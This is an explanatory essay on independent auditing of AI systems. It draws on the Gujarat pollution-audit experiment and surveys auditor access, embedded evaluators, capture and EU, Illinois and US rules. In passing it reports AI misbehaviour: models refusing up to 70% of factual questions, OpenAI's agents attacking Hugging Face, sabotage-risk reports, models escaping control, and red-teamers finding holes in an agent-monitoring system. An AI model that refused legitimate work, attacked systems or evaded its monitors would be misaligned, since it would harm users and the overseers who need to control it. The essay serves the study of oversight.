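Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly selected half of 473 plants. The changes were as follows:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
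- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, which implies a rate of about 6%. Plants audited this way also cut their pollution.

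In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under one arrangement with its reports under the other, so it did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. A randomly assigned auditor who is paid less than an audit costs still has to skip some of the work, and a plant can still offer a side payment to a better-paid auditor whose work isn't checked. If 20% of readings are checked, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 89% chance that at least one of them will be checked. Some of the second-year evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but that evidence did not come from random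 assignment.

Duflo and colleagues warn that these results, which concern pollution audits in one state, may not apply elsewhere, though they also cite evidence from finance. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

The Gujarat method works only if someone can check the auditor's answer. A second team can measure the same chimney or run the same claims through the benefit screener, but it has no accepted way to recheck a judgement that a frontier model has no hidden aims. The method is therefore a better guide to auditing hiring tools and benefit systems than to auditing frontier AI, although choosing and paying an auditor raises the same problems in both.

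### What an auditor can see

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a system. With black-box access to the benefit screener, an auditor can submit claims and read the scores. If she knows the right answers, she can count errors. She can also change one detail at a time, such as household size, to see whether the score changes. But she can find only the faults that her chosen claims trigger.

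Some developers also reveal limited information about how a model produced each output, such as the probability a language model gave to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues call this grey-box access. It can show that a model came close to answering a dangerous request it refused.

White-box access lets the auditor inspect a system's internals. For a neural network, she can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and use the result to search for failures far more efficiently than by guessing. She can also train a copy further to see whether safety training has only hidden a dangerous ability. Interpreting the internals has so far been less useful than these two methods, and in the AuditBench experiments it helped less than giving a model many varied prompts.

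Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to the documents, code, training data and test results that surround a system. An auditor of the benefit screener would often need this access most. Querying the screener, however many times, would not show that the vendor had tested 20 versions and published the best score. The auditor might also need to interview staff. Examining a 737 MAX would not have revealed that a Boeing employee had raised concerns about MCAS in 2016, but interviewing him might have.

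Brundage and colleagues combine access and scope in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust what the company says.

| Level | What the audit covers | Reliance on the company's word | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Substantial | Best current practice, and a proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
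| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well, with more private information | Less | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Less still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same full range, examined closely enough to rule out significant deception | Very little | Not yet feasible |

An auditor working at the lower levels may be unable to prove that it tested the model the company uses, or that the company handed over all its unfavourable results. Ruling out a substituted model or withheld results would probably require both honest staff and a technical way to check what runs on the company's computers.

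An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the developer is. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a developer is taking serious risks. If the vendor wrote only "audited to AAL-2" in its brochure, the official would still need to read the audit's conclusion.

### Outside assessments of frontier models

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR read the unredacted report, agreed that the risk was very low, and commented on whether Anthropic's planned redactions were appropriate. But Anthropic chose METR as the reviewer and assembled the evidence. METR itself said that criticising a developer's case is different from building its own case for or against safety. A reviewer in this position can find a weak step in the argument but is less likely to find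 a document the company left out.

METR later had much better access and more control over scope for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies provided their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR ran its own tests and wrote the public report, but the companies kept a large say over publication because each approved which of its private information METR could disclose.

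Outside reviewers can also publicly disagree with the companies they review. In autumn 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low. METR also reported that autumn that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. These findings are stronger evidence of useful scrutiny than a favourable review, because they alerted OpenAI to specific faults that its own staff had apparently missed.

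In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, while o3, a model trained to reason before answering, behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better. In one of OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions but gave fewer false answers than OpenAI's reasoning models.

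A rival has the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to report them. It may also hold back, because the other company could retaliate and both gain if the public thinks AI is safe. In this case each company chose its own tests, so neither could steer the other towards easy questions. But they mainly queried the models, with some safeguards relaxed, and each knew its own models better than its rival's. The results were therefore useful for finding particular faults but poor evidence of which company was safer overall.

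A government can pay for tests without relying on fees from the companies. Suppose a public institute tests whether a developer's new model can break into a simulated company network, and the model succeeds every time. The institute then discloses that a setup error gave the model more access at the start than the testers intended.

The error probably made the task easier, so the result might overstate what the model could do against a similar network without the error. Readers could allow for this because the institute disclosed the error, which a company writing its own brochure would be tempted to leave out.

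An outside test adds little when a developer has already rated its model as dangerous, and more when the developer says the model is safe, because developers rarely have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of their products to a regulator.

Public money also doesn't guarantee independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office asked officials at the US government's AI testing centre to report to it informally, although the centre is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. An assessor that depends on a government may be free of the developer's influence but still have a reason to please a minister or president who wants a particular answer.

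### Evaluators inside the company

Outside tests often come just before a model's release, when the developer has finished most of its work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do harm while a company is still using it internally, and the risk depends partly on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings. Apollo cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator and would benefit if companies accepted its argument, but its point about timing doesn't depend on its motives.

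In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on frontier companies to give outside evaluators continuing access comparable to an employee's (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to providing this access and called on governments to require it of other companies. One reason Amodei gave was that published reports, however long, are not enough. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

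Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Another person familiar with such dealings said that the information a company wants to protect can overlap with what readers need to judge a risk. For example, a detail of a model's design might interest a competitor and also explain why the model is hard to monitor.

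Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Сизов's Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of the terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, which include customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are designed. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, without revealing what the redaction covers.

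This largely answers the objection about redaction, because readers can learn that Anthropic removed something METR thought should stay. But the category for model design could still cover information that matters for safety, and readers can't judge a dispute about text they can't see. The arrangement also depends on METR being willing to complain about its host.

Capture becomes a worry when evaluators work inside the company they evaluate. Amodei cited banking as a precedent for this arrangement, since government supervisors sometimes work inside large banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks, and quoted an employee who said capture had set in within three weeks. Those supervisors had legal powers and did not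 need a bank's permission to be there, but AI evaluators have neither advantage when a company invites them in voluntarily.

METR has the right to publish, a protection that bank supervisors usually lack. Its reputation would suffer if it overlooked an obvious problem that later became public, whereas most bank supervision is confidential. Regularly replacing evaluators could also help, and Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between companies and their auditors.

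According to Reuters, companies have considered preventing evaluators who work inside one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would make it harder for secrets to leak to a rival. But it could also make capture more likely, because it would tie evaluators more closely to one company and prevent them from comparing its practices with those of others.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its choice of the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator shows how hard this standard can be to apply. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also sells services based on Anthropic's models, and the two companies set up a joint business group for this in 2025.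 Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it has a commercial reason to want customers to trust those models.

Shared beliefs can also limit independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been criticized for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Such ties could make evaluators stricter about dangers the movement worries about, such as AI escaping human control, and less attentive to others, such as discrimination. Including evaluators with different backgrounds would help more than looking for people with no opinions.

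OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised.

A more basic objection is that companies still choose their own evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Giving evaluators better access doesn't answer this objection, but a legal requirement could if someone other than the developer chose them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

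### Funding, accreditation and safe harbours

The Gujarat experiment suggests paying auditors from a common fund. Developers could contribute to it, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computing, and the fund could assign an auditor to each developer. No auditor would lose income by failing a particular developer. The people running the fund would be the obvious targets for lobbying, so they would also need to be independent.

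The United States nearly tried a version of this for credit ratings. In 2010 the Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, so that banks could no longer choose the most generous one. The final law only required regulators to study the idea, and they never adopted it. Companies that benefit from choosing their assessors have a strong reason to resist losing that choice.

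Anthropic has proposed something similar for AI. Its June 2026 policy framework, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, would require the largest developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from seeking out lenient ones. This would improve considerably on present practice, since Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators.

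A clearinghouse could keep a list of qualified auditors, match them with developers and remove those who do poor work. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of accreditation and a body to oversee the auditors themselves. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to inspect financial auditors. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors tend to pick risky audits, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. Still, the finding suggests that even qualified auditors need someone to check their work.

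Accreditation alone did not make audits reliable in Gujarat. The regulator already certified audit teams every two years and required them to have suitable degrees, yet nearly three in ten of the checked readings were false passes. A clearinghouse for AI auditors would also need something like Gujarat's repeat visits, such as having a second team redo part of an audit.

None of this helps a researcher whom no developer has invited. The terms of many AI services restrict the probing that a good test requires, so a company can close her account, and she may worry about being sued or accused of hacking. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Brundage and colleagues also want lawmakers to provide such protection, but only to researchers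 who follow established practices, so that a criminal can't escape liability by claiming to do research.

A safe harbour costs little and lets the researcher decide what to test, how broadly to test it and whether to publish the results, but it gives her no more access than a customer has. She could keep her account after publishing evidence that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write poor English, but she would not know whether the company had found the same fault a year earlier.

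## Where independent audits are required or promised

Lawmakers have begun to require outside assessment of AI, though rarely for systems like the benefit screener. The rules differ in whom they cover, who does the assessment, what standard applies, who reads the result, and what happens after a failure. Most leave at least one of these choices to the company.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

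The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its use falls in one of eight areas listed in Annex III, or if it belongs to certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires an outside assessor for far fewer systems than that, although press accounts often report that every high-risk system needs one.

In seven of the eight areas, developers assess their own systems. These areas include education, employment, policing, migration, and essential services such as public benefits and credit scoring. The vendor of the benefit screener would therefore decide for itself whether its product met the Act's requirements. Before using the screener, the agency would have to assess its effect on people's rights, but it would also do that assessment itself.

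artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out the developer's procedure, called internal control. The developer checks its own quality management system, then goes through its technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the rules on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. It also checks that the way it designed the system, and plans to monitor it, matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and enters the system in an EU database. The official could read the declaration there, along with instructions that must state the system's accuracy. She could not see the tests behind that figure, though a regulator could demand the documentation.

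The eighth area is biometrics, which includes recognising people by their faces and inferring their emotions. A developer that has fully applied the EU's recognised technical standards may choose between internal control and a notified body, which is an outside assessor approved by a national authority. If the standards don't exist yet, or the developer has applied only some of them, it must use a notified body. It can normally choose which one, much as polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public regulator assesses it instead.

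AI in regulated products follows the rules for the product. Software that helps radiologists read mammograms would normally need an outside assessor, called a notified body, because EU law on medical devices requires one for most diagnostic software. But a manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessor just because its product contains AI. If the product's law lets manufacturers that follow recognised standards assess themselves, they can still do so, provided they also follow standards that cover the AI requirements.

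According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside assessment of systems beyond product safety, at least at first, because professional certifiers had most of their experience in that field. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. The plan is sensible, but the Commission will learn how well internal control works only if regulators recheck some of the systems that developers have passed.

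None of this applies yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for products. The EU delayed them because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that bought a screener in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the vendor had to complete even a self-assessment. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to avoid significant design changes, including ones that would fix faults.

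Once the duties apply, a developer that substantially modifies a system must assess it again. Regulators can order a non-compliant system off the market, and fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The Commission has had stronger powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, its AI Office may evaluate a model if it can't tell from the developer's information whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Office may also investigate Europe-wide risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It can do this work itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. The article doesn't require the Office to evaluate any model, so a developer can release a new one without an EU evaluation.

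If the European Commission decides to evaluate a model, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand the model's weights, its source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't see what the testers are doing and prepare its model for their questions.

The same regulation sets a fairly demanding test of independence. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, managers, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, and the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably for the best. METR and Apollo Research have some of the most relevant experience partly because they have worked with frontier developers, and a strict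 ban might leave the Commission with only experts who have never examined a frontier model.

The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. But for now, the Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice". These talks may well fix problems faster than a legal case, but the public learns little from them.

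### Very large platforms

Article 37 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks its algorithms create.

The Act goes further than most AI laws in defining independence. An auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after. The fee can't depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The platform still chooses its auditor. Gujarat had a stricter limit of three years, and many of its auditors still reported false readings.

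The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. The company must send the report to regulators and publish it within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information from the public version. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

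Under the Digital Omnibus, regulators assessing an AI system inside a very large platform are supposed to start with the platform's risk assessments and audits. A chatbot built into a popular search engine could therefore come under an annual outside audit, but a program that helps decide who keeps their housing benefit would not.

### Illinois and California

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from asking companies to document their safety procedures to asking them to show that they work. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to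 Regulate Frontier AI*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits and some other duties start a year later.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework and the law's rules on what to publish. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the company recognises dangerous abilities and how it manages models it uses only internally. But the developer decides how strict its commitments are. A company that promised to test every model for a week could pass its audit after doing less testing than a company that promised a month and failed.

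Publishing the framework reduces this weakness. Anyone can read a developer's promises and criticise weak ones, but only someone with inside access can check whether the company keeps them. A developer that materially weakens its framework must also publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a largely unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. The law would not cover a screener that wrongly stopped the rent money of 4,900 households.

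The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The Senate's version doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a consulting firm that sells services based on a developer's models could audit that developer. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read those documents on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

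Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It must also send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact all these copies to protect, for example, trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. So the state, like the public, may have to rely on a redacted report, while the Commission can demand access itself.

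A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $600 million. The penalties are unlikely to deter a large developer, though a signed report that it had broken its safety promises might worry its customers and investors.

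Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Trade groups criticised it over liability, standards and its effect on open-source work. The concern about standards is reasonable, since the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing practice, and little such practice exists yet for frontier AI. This matters less when auditors check whether a company kept specific promises than when they judge whether its model is safe.

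Another objection is that companies will have to follow a different law in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. Supporters instead see the states as building a national standard. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The Illinois law also lets developers comply by meeting a federal standard that requires similar audits and that the state has recognised as at least roughly equivalent.

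California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed into law on 9 September 2026, set rules for auditors and provide for a registry due by 2029, so Illinois's first audits may take place before the registry exists. As in Gujarat, a list of approved auditors probably won't be enough unless someone rechecks their work.

### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord.

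The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

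These commitments don't define "independent". A company could hire a safety organisation with no other ties to it, or a consulting firm that also sells the company's products. The commitments also don't specify what the auditor should examine, who will read the report or when the work must be finished, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December for an audit the following year. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and a company would not be fined for ignoring it, though it would be embarrassed.

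Speed is the best argument for the accord. If the companies keep their word, all six will have an auditor a year before Illinois requires one. The accord may change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had agreements with outside evaluators, but could matter more at companies that had done less. The government also runs tests separately from the accord. NIST reports that its AI testing centre, CAISI, has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, under voluntary agreements with developers.

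The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill whose text dates from July, would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Its full name, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, suggests that this oversight would include outside assessment.

People who want outside assessment also disagree about whether the government should do it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on one proposed federal framework, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government assessors might therefore be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But the framework would let a developer release its model if the government missed a deadline, so an understaffed agency would provide little protection. Private auditors could add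 capacity, but they would need protection from pressure by the companies that hire them.

| Regime | Who is assessed | Who assesses | Against what | Who sees the result | What can follow a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, seven areas including benefits and hiring (from December 2027) | High-risk systems | The developer | The Act's requirements | Regulators on request; the public sees a declaration | Withdrawal; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
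| EU AI Act, biometrics (from December 2027) | High-risk systems | The developer if it fully applies the standards, otherwise an outside body | The Act's requirements | Regulators, and any outside body involved | The same; no sale without a required certificate |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (since August 2026) | Models the AI Office selects | The AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission | The Act's duties, and large-scale risks | The Commission | Orders to reduce risk; fines; withdrawal |
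| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms, every year | An auditor the platform hires | The Act's duties | Regulators; the public, with redactions | A month to respond; fines up to 6% of turnover for breaches |
| Illinois (from January 2028) | Large frontier developers, every year | An auditor the developer hires | Mainly the developer's own framework | The state and the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
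| White House accord (auditor due by 31 December 2026) | Six companies | An auditor the company hires | Left open | Left open | No legal penalty |

### Twenty other jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. The sample includes the European Union but not the United States or China. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the four areas examined: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents.

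However, only 22% of the provisions in the survey are legally binding, and no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated. Many governments have set up bodies that can evaluate models, but almost all of these bodies lack the power to act on their findings. If they find that a model is dangerous, they can only advise people not to use it.

The 22% is a share of provisions, so a line in a national strategy counts as much as an article of the AI Act, and the figure doesn't measure how much assessment takes place. The survey is a working draft that covers the rules as of 30 July 2026, and some countries' rules may soon change. Schwab and colleagues note that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample.

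Governments have a practical reason to regulate lightly, because they have little power over companies based abroad. Schwab and colleagues discuss analyst Anton Leicht's argument that these countries can't do much to constrain frontier developers and should focus on how people use AI within their borders. This is good advice for benefit systems, because a government can set conditions on what its own agencies buy, wherever the vendor is based. It is less helpful if the danger lies in the model itself, since every system built on that model may inherit it.

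Researchers also disagree about whether strict rules in one place protect people elsewhere. Some cited in the survey think a developer can sell the same model everywhere but prepare the full safety paperwork only for Europe. Others reply that many of the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code of practice apply to the model itself, and that maintaining a less safe version for other markets would be expensive. A published audit can also help people outside the place that required it. If an auditor in Illinois finds that a developer has broken its safety commitments, a ministry in Nairobi can read the report before deciding whether to buy the developer's model.
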